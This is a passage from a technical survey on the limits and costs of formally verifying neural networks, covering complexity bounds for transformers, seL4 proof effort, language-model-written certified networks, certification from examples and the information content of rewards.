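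If the computation uses the whole row as a binary counter, it takes at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ rows to finish. With n = 10, a row has 1,024 cells and the shortest input the transformer accepts has more than 10³⁰⁸ rows, so a verifier that tried inputs in order of length would never reach it in practice.

Formulas of linear temporal logic can describe the same sets of inputs as these transformers, but some must be exponentially longer than the transformer they match. Finite automata, machines with a fixed list of states, can need doubly exponential size. Checking whether a temporal formula has any solution takes only polynomial memory in the formula's length, so a verifier can translate the transformer into a formula, which may be exponentially longer, and check that. The hardness result means no method can do fundamentally better in every case.

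The specification is always that the transformer accepts no input. The description length that matters is the transformer's, and a shorter description makes the system harder to check.

Other kinds of transformer can be even harder to verify. According to Bergsträßer and colleagues, Marco Sälzer and others proved in 2026 that verification is undecidable for transformers that average over positions, if their numbers can have any finite precision. These models can count without limit, which lets them check a record of any program's run. Deciding whether such a model accepts any input at all can then amount to deciding whether the program halts.

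A verification problem that is undecidable in general can still be solved for particular programs. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) work with C-RASP, a small programming language that captures much of what transformers can learn. A C-RASP program can check that brackets match by counting them, requiring that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the totals are equal at the end. No algorithm can decide for every C-RASP program whether it accepts any input. But Jiang and colleagues translated the programs into a language for embedded systems that has good verifiers, and for each of their benchmarks, finding a program from examples and verifying it took at most 300 seconds in total. The benchmark programs are tiny compared with a language model.

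Deployed language models also don't meet the assumptions behind these results. They use a fixed number of bits for each value, so they can't count without limit, and they accept a limited number of tokens, so they can't take inputs with 10³⁰⁸ rows. The token limit also makes the number of possible prompts finite, so verification is decidable for a model that responds deterministically. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 and a limit of a million tokens, there are about 10⁵'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ prompts.

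With a fixed limit on prompt length, finding a counterexample is again in NP, because a prompt within the limit is short and running the model on it confirms the violation. The problem is also NP-hard, since a transformer can treat its input tokens as truth values for the variables of a 3-SAT formula and check the clauses. The limit therefore lowers the problem from EXPSPACE-complete to NP-complete, but no algorithm can solve every case quickly if P ≠ NP.

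Most deployed models generate words partly at random, so a property has to state which outputs are possible or how probable they may be. A model that can store notes elsewhere and read them back isn't limited to what fits in its input, so the claim has to include the storage.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

P ≠ NP would rule out a polynomial-time verifier for all ReLU networks, but it would still allow running times such as 2 to the power √n, which grow more slowly than 2ⁿ. To rule these out, researchers often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) states the hypothesis as the existence of a constant c > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2ᶜⁿ steps, ignoring polynomial factors. A strong form of the hypothesis held that, as the clauses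 get longer, no algorithm does much better than trying all 2ⁿ assignments.

Both are false. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that OpenAI published a refutation on 26 October 2026, found by its AI and checked in the proof language Lean. Anthropic announced a nearly identical proof hours later. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that both companies' models had found their proofs on 16 October, and that Anthropic estimates more than 800 papers had relied on the hypothesis.

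Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms as

2 to the power O(n log log n / √(log n)),

for clauses of any fixed length. For large n, this exponent is smaller than cn for every c > 0, which refutes ETH. Because the same bound holds for every fixed clause length, it refutes the strong form too. A related hypothesis about formulas whose clauses can have any length is still open.

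Before October, the reduction from 3-SAT supported the claim that verifying a ReLU network with N units takes at least 2ᶜᴺ steps in the worst case, for some c > 0. It no longer does, but a slightly weaker claim still follows from an older assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. Brunner and colleagues show that this hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2 to the power n^(1−ε) steps, for any ε > 0. The new algorithms don't contradict the hypothesis, because √(log n) grows more slowly than any power of n.

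They also prove that the exponent carries over to any problem that 3-SAT reduces to with at most proportional growth in size. The reduction above meets this condition because it turns n variables and m clauses into a network with 2n + m units. If the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true, no algorithm can verify every ReLU network with N units in, say, 2 to the power N⁰·⁹⁹ steps, which is as discouraging in practice as the old claim.

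The new algorithms don't make verifiers faster either. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. A speed-up for 3-SAT also carries over to another problem only if that problem can be translated into 3-SAT with few enough variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives examples from graph theory in which a natural translation needs about n log n variables, which is enough to remove the advantage. The obvious translation of a neural network needs variables for every weight, and networks usually have far more weights than units, so solving the translated problem offers no clear advantage over splitting on the units.

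Neither the NP-completeness of ReLU verification nor the EXPSPACE result for transformers depends on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Whether P equals NP is still an open question.

### Trakhtenbrot's wall

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that limiting an AI system to finite hardware doesn't make its safety verifiable. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can verify one fixed finite system, but argues that a useful guarantee for a self-modifying system has to cover all possible finite configurations, and that a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot makes this impossible. The paper's term for this obstacle is "Trakhtenbrot's Wall".

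Trakhtenbrot's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. In any particular finite building, one can check a first-order sentence such as "every door has a key that opens no other door" by going through the doors and keys. But for any program, one can write a sentence that is false only in structures that record a complete run of the program, from start to halt. This sentence is true in all finite structures exactly when the program never halts.

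The theorem is correct, but it applies only to structures of unlimited size. If a company certifies its system only for machines with up to a terabyte of memory, the number of possible configurations is finite, so the theorem doesn't apply. This is true even if the program can rewrite its own code, because doing so only changes the contents of memory. An exhaustive search of the machine's states, however long it takes, covers every version the program could turn itself into. If someone later expands the memory beyond a terabyte, the company needs a new certificate.

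Like Rice's theorem, Trakhtenbrot's theorem doesn't rule out deciding individual cases. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem excludes only an algorithm that gives the right answer for every self-modifying system. Gumbau Mezquita nevertheless concludes that safety can be certified to last only if a system eventually stops changing what it computes, but a door controller could be a counterexample. Suppose a fixed outer program opens the door whenever there is a fire and otherwise passes the decision to an inner program, which always answers within a second and rewrites itself every night but can't alter the outer one. The way the controller treats visitors may keep changing forever, but a short proof shows that it will always open the door in a fire.

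The paper also claims that, for single finite systems, some specifications have no sub-exponential verification procedure if P ≠ PSPACE. Some of these specifications are PSPACE-hard to check, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory. If P ≠ PSPACE, no polynomial-time procedure can check these in every case. So no verifier can be sound, complete and fast for all of them, and this part of the argument is valid.

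PSPACE-completeness does not rule out a sub-exponential procedure, even if P ≠ PSPACE, because many running times lie between polynomial and exponential. For example, some PSPACE-complete problems can be solved in about 2ⁿ steps on inputs of length n. If every input to such a problem is padded with blank symbols to length N = n², the problem is still PSPACE-complete, since adding the blanks takes only polynomial time. But the same algorithm, ignoring the blanks, now solves it in about 2^√N steps, which is sub-exponential. To rule out sub-exponential procedures, Gumbau Mezquita would need a stronger assumption, similar to ETH but for PSPACE. The fate of ETH shows that such an assumption can fail while P versus NP and P versus PSPACE stay open.

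Gumbau Mezquita illustrates the claim with chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions on the standard board and, according to the paper, is PSPACE-complete on N × N boards. But a complexity class describes how the computation required grows with N, and the standard board has a fixed size. A complete table of best moves for that board exists in principle, whether or not P equals PSPACE. Verifying a chess program's every move is hard because there are about 10⁴⁴ positions to check, unless someone finds a way to deal with most of them together.

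## What makes a proof long or short in practice

Complexity classes describe how the work required for the hardest cases grows with problem size, but engineers need to know how long a proof will be for the system they have. The best evidence comes from conventional software, where researchers have written large machine-checked proofs and measured them.

### What it cost to verify seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. In 2009 its developers finished proving that its C code does what a formal specification requires. They used Isabelle, a proof assistant, in which people write the steps of a proof and the program checks them. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and the proof covers 7,500 of them, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*.

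People often say that verifying seL4 took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (microkerneldude, 2025) corrects both figures. The 200,000 lines include proofs generated by software, and people wrote about 165,000. The 20 person-years include work on reusable libraries, and verifying seL4 itself took 11. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (Heiser, Velickovic et al., 2025) gives a similar figure of about 12 person-years and a cost of about $350 per line of code, or roughly $3 million in total.

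Changes to the kernel create more verification work. Donaldson (2026) recounts that adding one feature, a way for programs to reply to messages, led to about a person-year of re-verification. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020) reports that the specifications and proofs had grown to 480,000 lines by 2014.

Researchers often compare projects by lines of proof per line of code. microkerneldude calls this ratio meaningless and uses a sorting function to show why. A weak specification requires only that the output be in order and have the right length, which a function that always returned 0, 1, 2 and so on would satisfy. A stronger one also requires every number in the output to occur in the input, but a function that turned [1, 0, 1] into [0, 0, 1] would still pass. A full specification requires each number to occur equally often in both lists. The same sorting code can meet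 all three specifications, but the proof gets longer as the specification gets stronger.

### Statement size and proof size

Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, looked for something engineers could measure before writing a proof. They analysed 15,018 lemmas (the intermediate statements that make up a large proof), whose proofs total about 215,000 lines. The lemmas came from four parts of the seL4 project and two projects in the Archive of Formal Proofs, an online collection of Isabelle proofs.

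*Automation for Proof Engineering* (Matichuk, 2018) defines the size of a statement as the number of distinct concepts needed to write it, including those in its definitions, in the definitions of those concepts, and so on. This avoids a weakness of counting the nodes in a formula, which treats "harmful" as one symbol however complicated its definition is. A statement of a few symbols can therefore be large. In one example, a short formula has a size of 306, and two of its concepts have sizes of 100 and 200. The size of a proof is the number of lines needed to state and prove a lemma and all its supporting lemmas from the same project.

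Proof size grew roughly with the square of statement size, so a statement twice as large needed a proof about four times as long. This is probably because people have to show that each part of the program preserves each required property. With 10 properties and 1,000 lines of code, there are 10,000 combinations, and doubling both numbers gives 40,000. Earlier research found that effort grows in proportion to proof length, so effort should roughly quadruple too.

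The curve's R², a common measure of fit that is 1 when a curve matches the data perfectly, ranged from 0.154 to 0.845 across the six projects. The worst fit came from a part of seL4 in which many statements mention large definitions unnecessarily. After a correction for this, R² was between 0.73 and 0.937. However, the correction removes concepts whose definitions the proof never uses, so engineers can't calculate it until they have the proof.

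The relationship is weaker outside these projects. In *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*, Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues repeated the analysis on all 215 entries then in the archive. About half had an R² below 0.5 or too few lemmas to analyse. Even among the entries that fitted best, which were mostly about software, the coefficient of squared statement size ranged from 0.07 to 21.29. For a statement of size 100, that term alone ranges from 700 lines to more than 200,000. Blanchette and colleagues conclude that nobody can estimate proof length from statement size alone.

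The verified systems CertiKOS and SeKVM also have specifications of similar length, about 1,400 and 1,700 lines, but their proofs have 95,000 and 24,000 lines. The work of formalising mathematics seems no easier to predict. *FormaTheoria* (2026), which describes a translation of research on finite groups into more than 994,000 lines of Lean, reports only a weak relationship between the length of the original texts and the work of formalising them.

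Matichuk gives two extreme cases that no such measure could handle. Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to state, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it. A program might contain 100,000 lines of complicated code but be trivial to verify because it returns immediately without running any of them.

If proof size grows with the square of specification size, splitting a system into ten independent parts, each with a tenth of the specification, would cut the total proof to a tenth. In practice the reduction is smaller, because the parts need their own specifications and someone has to prove that they work together. microkerneldude doubts that splitting would help with seL4, where almost everything is connected to everything else. Heiser and colleagues designed LionsOS, an operating system that runs on seL4, as a collection of small components, partly to make later verification feasible.

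### Cost is different from strength

If A implies B and the implication is easy to prove, adding a few lines to any proof of A gives a proof of B. The shortest proof of B therefore can't be much longer than the shortest proof of A. This partly supports what the sorting example might suggest, that stronger statements always need longer proofs.

A proof can be easier to find when the statement is stronger. Take the claim that the sum of the first n odd numbers is always a perfect square. Knowing only that one sum is a square does not show that the next one is. The stronger claim that the sum equals n² is easy to prove by induction, because the next odd number is 2n + 1 and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)².

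When neither of two statements implies the other, the length of their proofs doesn't indicate which is stronger. The rule that a door opens in a fire takes one line to prove for a controller that always opens the door. The rule that the door stays closed to strangers carries only half as many bits, but proving it for a complicated controller might take thousands of lines.

*Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (Baumann, Beckert and colleagues, 2012) describes a trade-off in verifying large programs. Engineers give each function a contract that states what it requires and what it guarantees. A stronger guarantee makes the function itself harder to verify, but makes the functions that rely on it easier to verify. The paper therefore recommends contracts that are just strong enough to verify the functions that rely on them.

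Baumann and colleagues note that two contracts can specify the same behaviour, but the wording of one can make it much more useful to the verification tool. For example, suppose a function returns r, the whole-number part of the square root of x. One contract could require r to be the largest whole number whose square is at most x, and another could require r² ≤ x < (r + 1)². Both permit the same answers, but the first refers to all whole numbers, while the second gives a solver two inequalities to work with.

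### Language models that write proofs

Language models are reducing the human effort that proofs require. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 200,000 steps from seL4's proofs, with explanations, leaving out the theorems they tested it on. It proved 51.67% of 660 seL4 theorems. The best earlier result was 27.06%, which GPT-4 achieved on a different selection of 340 theorems. The new model also proved 53.88% of 451 theorems from three security projects.

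The model received the relevant definitions and earlier lemmas with each theorem. Choosing those lemmas is a large part of the work, and people had already done it, so the success rate does not show how much of the seL4 proof the model could have produced from scratch.

This model is small, and larger ones can do more. Donaldson found that the leading models of late 2025 were much better at formal proof than earlier ones, and used one to complete a sizeable proof in Lean despite having no experience with the language. Checking still takes computer time. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports that a single step in one part of the seL4 proof takes more than a minute. A proof assistant checks a model's proof in the same way as a person's, so the theorem guarantees the same thing whoever wrote the proof.

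### Understanding a trained network can shorten the proof

Programmers usually know why their code works, and they can organise a proof around that explanation. Training produces a network without one. To see what difference an explanation makes, suppose that a trained door controller receives the fire bit and 24 other on/off signals. It adds 10 points for a fire and subtracts between 0.45 and 0.55 points for each other signal that is on. The door opens if the total is above zero. We want to prove how often the door opens during a fire if all combinations of the other signals are equally likely:

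| Method of proof | Cases to check | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run the controller on every combination | 16,777,216 | The exact figure |
| Count the signals that are on, and subtract 0.55 for each | 25 | At least 99.67% |
| Assume that all 24 signals are on | 1 | None |

The second proof is short because it uses the fact that the 24 weights are nearly equal. With up to 18 signals on, the controller subtracts at most 9.9 points, so the door opens. The proof counts every combination with more signals on as a failure, although many of them also open the door. The third proof is shorter still, but its bound on the points subtracted is 24 × 0.55 = 13.2, which is too high to guarantee that the door ever opens. A shorter proof usually gives a less exact result, but a better explanation of the network can reduce this loss of exactness.

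In 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues developed this idea under the name "compact proofs". They trained small transformers to find the largest number in a short list. A proof by testing every list of four numbers from 0 to 63 takes 64⁴ runs, or about 16.8 million. The researchers found that attention in these networks gives more weight to larger numbers, and the rest of the network copies the number with the most weight to the output. A proof can check these two steps separately, using far fewer comparisons.

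The researchers tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more accurate explanations gave tighter guarantees. The main obstacle was noise. Each part of a trained network differs slightly from the explanation, often without any pattern. A short proof has to use the worst case for each difference, even if most of the differences cancel out in practice, and these worst cases add up across the network.

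Later in 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the method to networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proof took about a third as long as exhaustive testing and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. Attempting a proof can also test an explanation, since explanations from earlier research had seemed to describe how such networks work but gave no useful guarantee.

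All of these networks are tiny, and their tasks have exact right answers.

### Networks that a language model writes

A more direct way to get a network with a simple explanation is to write its weights deliberately. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi et al., 2026) studied 15 small networks that a language model wrote from plain-language specifications. The model produced a Python program that set every weight without using training data.

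The researchers proved that 12 of the 15 networks are exactly right on every input in a stated domain. Each proof took about a minute of computer time or less. A network for income tax was within $1.90 of the correct amount for every income up to $2 million. The other two networks interpret noisy signals, where no exact answer exists, so the researchers compared them with the best possible statistical guess.

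One of the 12 networks applies the Luhn checksum, which catches mistyped card numbers. The rule doubles every other digit and, if the result has two digits, adds them, so 7 becomes 14 and then 5. A number is valid if the resulting digits add up to a multiple of 10. There are 10¹⁶ possible 16-digit numbers, far too many to test individually.

However, the network's hidden units all work from the same running total, so two numbers with the same total produce the same output. Each digit contributes between 0 and 9, whether or not the rule doubles it. The proof goes through the digits one at a time:

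1. After the first digit, there are 10 possible totals, from 0 to 9.
2. Adding each possible second digit to each of these totals gives only 19 different results, from 0 to 18.
3. Each further digit adds nine more possible totals. After 16 digits there are 145, from 0 to 144.
4. For each of the 145 totals, check that the network answers "valid" exactly when the total is divisible by 10.

The proof takes about 11,000 additions and 145 checks, and it covers all 10¹⁶ numbers. A computer finished it in a tenth of a second. Verifying networks of this type is NP-complete in general, but this one is easy to verify because so many inputs lead to the same state.

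### When rounding can't affect the result

The Luhn proof uses exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Because of this rounding, Katz and colleagues couldn't guarantee that their Reluplex program was sound. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a condition under which the rounding never happens.

Their networks run in float32, a number format with 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but not 16,777,217. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice leaves it unchanged, because each result is rounded back down, but adding 2 in one step gives 16,777,218. The order of additions can therefore change the answer, and different hardware may add the same numbers in different orders.

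The condition applies to each unit in the network. Every term the unit adds must be a whole number times the same small binary fraction, such as 1/16, and the absolute values of those whole numbers must add up to at most 2²⁴ for every input. No partial sum can then exceed 2²⁴ times that fraction in absolute value, so the computer can represent every partial sum exactly and never has to round, whatever order it adds the terms in. The largest such totals in the Luhn network are 289 in the first layer and 44,405 in the second.

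The condition doesn't cover weights such as 0.01, which has no exact binary form. For a network that reads Roman numerals, the researchers instead proved that the total error is at most 0.0088, well below the 0.5 needed to change the answer. The guarantees also don't carry over to formats with fewer digits, which many AI chips use to save time.

### Where the networks fail

A certificate can also establish where a network stops working. For example, one network finds the shortest distance from a starting point to every other point in a graph. The starting point has a score of 4,096 and every other point starts at 0. In each round, the network compares each point's score with each neighbour's score minus the length of the edge between them, and keeps the highest. After enough rounds, a point at distance 7 has a score of 4,089, and the network subtracts this from 4,096 to get 7.

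But scores can't go below 0, so the network outputs 4,096 for every point further away than that. By checking the update rule on 17 million pairs of values, Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that the network is right for distances up to 4,096 and wrong beyond, on graphs of any size with edge lengths from 1 to 5. On a path with edges of length 5, they predicted that the first error would come at the 820th step, at a distance of 4,100, and it did. Earlier tests had used graphs with up to 200 points, where no distance can exceed 995, so they could not have found this problem.

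The network for days of the week had a simpler mistake. The language model had written one constant from memory as 4 instead of 5, so the network got every date wrong by one day. After correcting the constant, the researchers proved that the network was right for all dates from 1600 to 2399.

Testing would have caught the calendar error immediately, but other errors affect fewer inputs. The researchers made small changes to single weights in four of the networks, and 567 of the altered networks no longer gave the right answer on every input. Random tests with 20,000 inputs missed 42 of them. For a network that routes internet traffic, tests missed 29 of 158 faulty versions, because some routes apply to only a small share of addresses.

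### Thirty new specifications

The original tasks were familiar, so the language model might have remembered how to solve them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore generated 30 new specifications with random details: 10 checksums, 10 routing tables, five tax schedules and five calendars. A fresh session of Claude Opus 5.5 wrote each network and could not test it before submitting.

The researchers proved that 25 of the 30 first attempts were exactly right. The other five, the tax networks, were within $0.11 of the correct tax at every whole-dollar income up to $2 million when run with one order of additions. For all possible orders, the researchers could guarantee an error below $1 for only one of the five.

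An open model with 27 billion parameters passed the tests on 23 of the 30 specifications, and on 25 when it had more reasoning time and could run its code. It failed on nearly all the calendars. The success rate may not carry over to other kinds of specification, because the 30 tasks come from four families and the instructions included hints about a suitable method.

### The same architectures after training

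Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained networks on examples by gradient descent, the usual method, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce errors. They used the same architectures, and for most tasks also tried versions four times as wide:

| Task | Written network | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Luhn checksum | 100% | 49.3–51.0% |
| Day of the week, in centuries absent from training | 100% | 6.7–15.4% |
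| Roman numerals from 1,000, after training on 1 to 999 | 100% | 0% |
| Detecting check in chess | 100% | 88.9–89.1% |
| Routing | 100% | 98.2–98.5% |
| Checking completed Sudoku grids | 100% | 100% |

On the Luhn task, the trained networks did no better than guessing, even after 10 million examples. If we know any 15 of the 16 digits, exactly one of the ten possible values for the remaining digit makes the number valid. A pattern in only some of the digits therefore doesn't help predict validity, so training can't improve by learning partial patterns first. The researchers proved that the training signal becomes extremely weak across a large family of such checksums, but this doesn't prove that training must fail on Luhn itself.

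The calendar networks failed for lack of data. Their training dates ran from 1900 to 2099, so some inputs that represent other centuries were always 0, and the examples could not affect the weights on those inputs.

The written networks had an advantage in this comparison, because the language model had the rule and gradient descent had only examples. The comparison also shows that success on one task is weak evidence about performance on another, since training solved Sudoku completely, as far as the tests could detect.

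### What this implies for learned networks

A language model wrote all 12 certified networks, so the results don't show that anyone can certify a learned network as easily. The proofs were short because the model used simple weights and a clear method. Trained weights are usually irregular. In a trained Luhn network, two numbers with the same digit total could produce different values in the hidden units, so the 145 states could become trillions. Irregular weights also usually break the condition that rules out rounding.

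For the written Sudoku network, the researchers checked that the weights followed a fixed pattern, then used a counting argument to cover all 9⁸¹ completed grids. The trained Sudoku networks also got all 12,000 of their test grids right. They had the same specification and perhaps the same behaviour, but the counting argument didn't apply to their weights, and they have no certificate.

Writing the weights also requires an exact rule, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that an ordinary program is simpler if someone needs only the rule. They see a use for networks written this way on chips that run only neural networks, or as exact components inside larger learned systems. For tasks without an exact rule, such as recognising a dog, the examples may be the only specification.

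## Certifying a learned function from examples and samples

When labelled examples are the only specification, they can certify a learned system in two ways. They establish what the system does on every input if they rule out every other function the learner could have produced. If they are a random sample of the inputs the system will receive, they give an upper bound on how often it is wrong.

### How many examples identify a function

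The hypothesis class is the set of functions the learner could have produced. The certificate size of a target function is the smallest number of labelled examples needed to rule out every function in this class except the target.

Suppose the class for the door controller contains only three functions: "open exactly when there is a valid badge", "open exactly when the alarm is on" and "open exactly when there is a fire". A single example with a fire, no valid badge and no alarm, labeled "open", certifies the third function, because the other two would keep the door closed.

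Adding the eight functions that each differ from the fire function on exactly one input raises the certificate size from one to eight. One of them keeps the door shut when there is a fire, a badge and an alarm, and agrees with the fire function on the other seven inputs, so only the label for that one input can rule it out. Each of the other seven functions also needs its own label. The target and the correct labels are the same as before, so the increase comes entirely from the longer list of functions the learner might have learned instead.

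Every finite class of functions contains at least one with a small certificate. One way to find such a function is to repeatedly pick an input on which the remaining functions disagree and keep only those that give the less common label. Each step removes at least half of the remaining functions, so at most log₂ N labels (rounded up) reduce a class of N functions to one, and those labels certify it. But the procedure determines which function is left, and that function may not be one that anybody wants.

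### One extra gate

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, show that a tiny enlargement of the class can make every function in the original class hard to certify. They study circuits of threshold gates. Each gate adds up its inputs, multiplied by fixed weights, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. The proof alters a correct circuit in many different ways:

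1. Choose one input pattern, such as badge = 1, alarm = 0, fire = 0. A single new gate can detect it by checking whether badge − alarm − fire is at least 1, which is true only for this pattern.
2. Connect the new gate to the circuit's output gate with a weight large enough to outvote everything else. The altered circuit now gives the wrong answer for the chosen pattern and the original answer for every other input.
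3. Do the same for each pattern. With n input bits, this gives 2ⁿ altered circuits, each wrong on a different input.
4. An example can rule out a circuit only if the circuit gets that example wrong. Each example therefore rules out at most one altered circuit, and a certificate needs all 2ⁿ examples.

Each altered circuit has one more gate than the original and, as long as the class allows at least two layers, needs no extra layer. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also work out an example where the original certificate is small. The function outputs 1 when exactly one of its input bits is on, or when all of them are. If it has 20 input bits and the learner can use only two gates, the 232 inputs with 0, 1, 2, 19 or 20 bits on are enough to certify it. If the learner can use a third gate, certification takes all 1,048,576 inputs.

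A similar result holds for simplified transformers in which each attention head averages over the positions with the highest score. The enlarged model has one extra head in its last layer and six extra numbers at each position. The extra head gives a score of 2 to positions that conflict with the chosen pattern, 1 to positions that match it, and 0 to positions the pattern doesn't mention. If any position conflicts, the head averages only over conflicting positions and returns 0. If every position the pattern mentions matches, it returns 1, which triggers the wrong answer.

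These bounds apply to anyone who sees only inputs and outputs, but a verifier that reads the weights might find the extra gate or head directly.

Tolerating a few mistakes hardly helps. Even if a certificate only has to rule out functions that are wrong on more than n² inputs, its size still grows exponentially with n. Tolerating mistakes on a fixed fraction of inputs does help, because the number of examples then grows only with the logarithm of the size of the class. But with 50 input bits, tolerating mistakes on even 1% of inputs allows about 11 trillion of them.

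### Networks trained to check addition

The altered circuits exist in the class, but training might never produce anything like them. To see what training produces, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained small transformers with about 205,000 parameters each to decide whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers is correct. They also taught the networks the carries and other intermediate steps.

Before the final test, each network had to pass two checks without a single error, one on training data and one on validation data. Each check used up to 20,000 pairs of numbers. For each pair, the network had to accept the correct sum and reject every version of it with one bit flipped. The researchers then tested 150 networks for each length of number on pairs they had set aside:

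| Length of the numbers | Test examples | Networks with errors | Median number of errors in those networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 163,840 | 1 of 150 | 2 |
| 10 bits | 3,145,728 | 10 of 150 | 5 |
| 12 bits | 58,720,256 | 44 of 150 | 15.5 |

The faulty networks rarely made the same mistakes. At 10 bits, no two of the ten faulty networks were wrong on the same test example. At 12 bits, 40 of the 44 shared no errors with one another. Ten well-chosen examples would expose all ten faulty 10-bit networks, but choosing them requires knowing where the errors are. Random sampling from the test set needs 3,010,601 examples, about 96% of the set, for a 95% chance of catching all ten.

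The errors were concentrated in certain kinds of sum, so targeted tests do better. At 10 bits, the correct sums and the sums with a flip in one of the three highest bits make up a third of the test set but contain 90% of the examples that at least one network got wrong. At 12 bits, the same kinds of sum contain 80% of such examples, but one faulty network made no mistakes on them.

Training clearly favoured good functions. At 10 bits, 140 of the 150 networks passed the whole test, and the typical faulty network was wrong on fewer than two examples per million. Counting all the functions in the class does not reflect this bias, and Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave open whether the bias makes certification easier in general. Passing their test also does not fully certify a network, because the only wrong sums in the test are one bit away from the right one.

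### How many bits a label or a reward conveys

Instead of counting examples, we can count the information in them. A label conveys more when the learner didn't expect it. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of p, the label conveys −log₂ p bits. A pass/fail reward conveys, on average, at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits,

as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explains in *bits per sample*. For the door, the two signals are equivalent, because if "open" was wrong, the answer must be "closed". With many possible answers, they are very different. If the correct answer has a probability of 1 in 1,024, the label conveys 10 bits. The reward conveys only about 0.011 bits on average, because the result is nearly always a fail and the learner expected that.

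A pass/fail reward conveys the most information, 1 bit, when the model succeeds half the time. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, used this to speed up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. Their models made eight attempts at each task. Each reward conveys 1 bit if four attempts succeed, 0.54 bits if one succeeds, and nothing if all or none do. They restarted a model partway through a successful attempt if it mostly failed at a task, and partway through a failed attempt if it mostly succeeded. On a software engineering benchmark, a model with 14 billion parameters reached the ordinary method's best score in half the time.

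Other researchers have used the limit of 1 bit per attempt to estimate how much a model can learn from the rewards in a whole training run. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes a run with about 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each, so the rewards convey at most about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, made 5.3 million attempts in training, so its limit is 5.3 million bits.

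Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares these rewards with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict each token of existing text. Each token provides up to about 16 bits of information at first and perhaps 3 bits later, when the model can predict most of the text. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it gets one reward, so it receives less than 0.0001 bits per token. On tasks that take a million tokens, it receives less than one millionth of a bit per token.

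The estimates assume a single pass/fail reward at the end of each attempt. *sft v rl* (2025) reports the objection that this is a design choice, since a reward for each step or token could convey information in proportion to the length of the attempt. A score for partial success could also convey more than 1 bit, although Oxford AIGI doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. The 1-bit limit on a pass/fail reward applies only on average, and a success with a probability of one in a million conveys about 20 bits.

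These figures describe what the learner receives, not the size of the reward function. A grader can be one line of code that compares two numbers or a language model with billions of parameters, but a pass/fail result from either conveys at most 1 bit.

### Whether a few bits are enough

A few bits can change a capable model substantially. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) started with a 7-billion-parameter language model that solved 76% of a set of school mathematics problems. They froze the model and trained only 13 added numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 91%, while training the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions raised it to only 83%.

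Their explanation is that a worked solution doesn't show which of its features matter, so the model has to store the wording as well as the method. A reward separates the two because only the features that lead to correct answers are associated with higher rewards. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) similarly argues that pre-training supplies far more bits, but most of them are about predicting text, while nearly every bit of reward is about the task. The essay assumes that the reward measures exactly what people want.

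The 26 bytes describe the change to the original model, so they put an upper bound on the conditional complexity K(new model | old model). Describing the new model by itself still takes billions of numbers. Morris and colleagues also note that this family of models may have been pre-trained on similar problems, in which case the 13 numbers may have brought out an existing skill.

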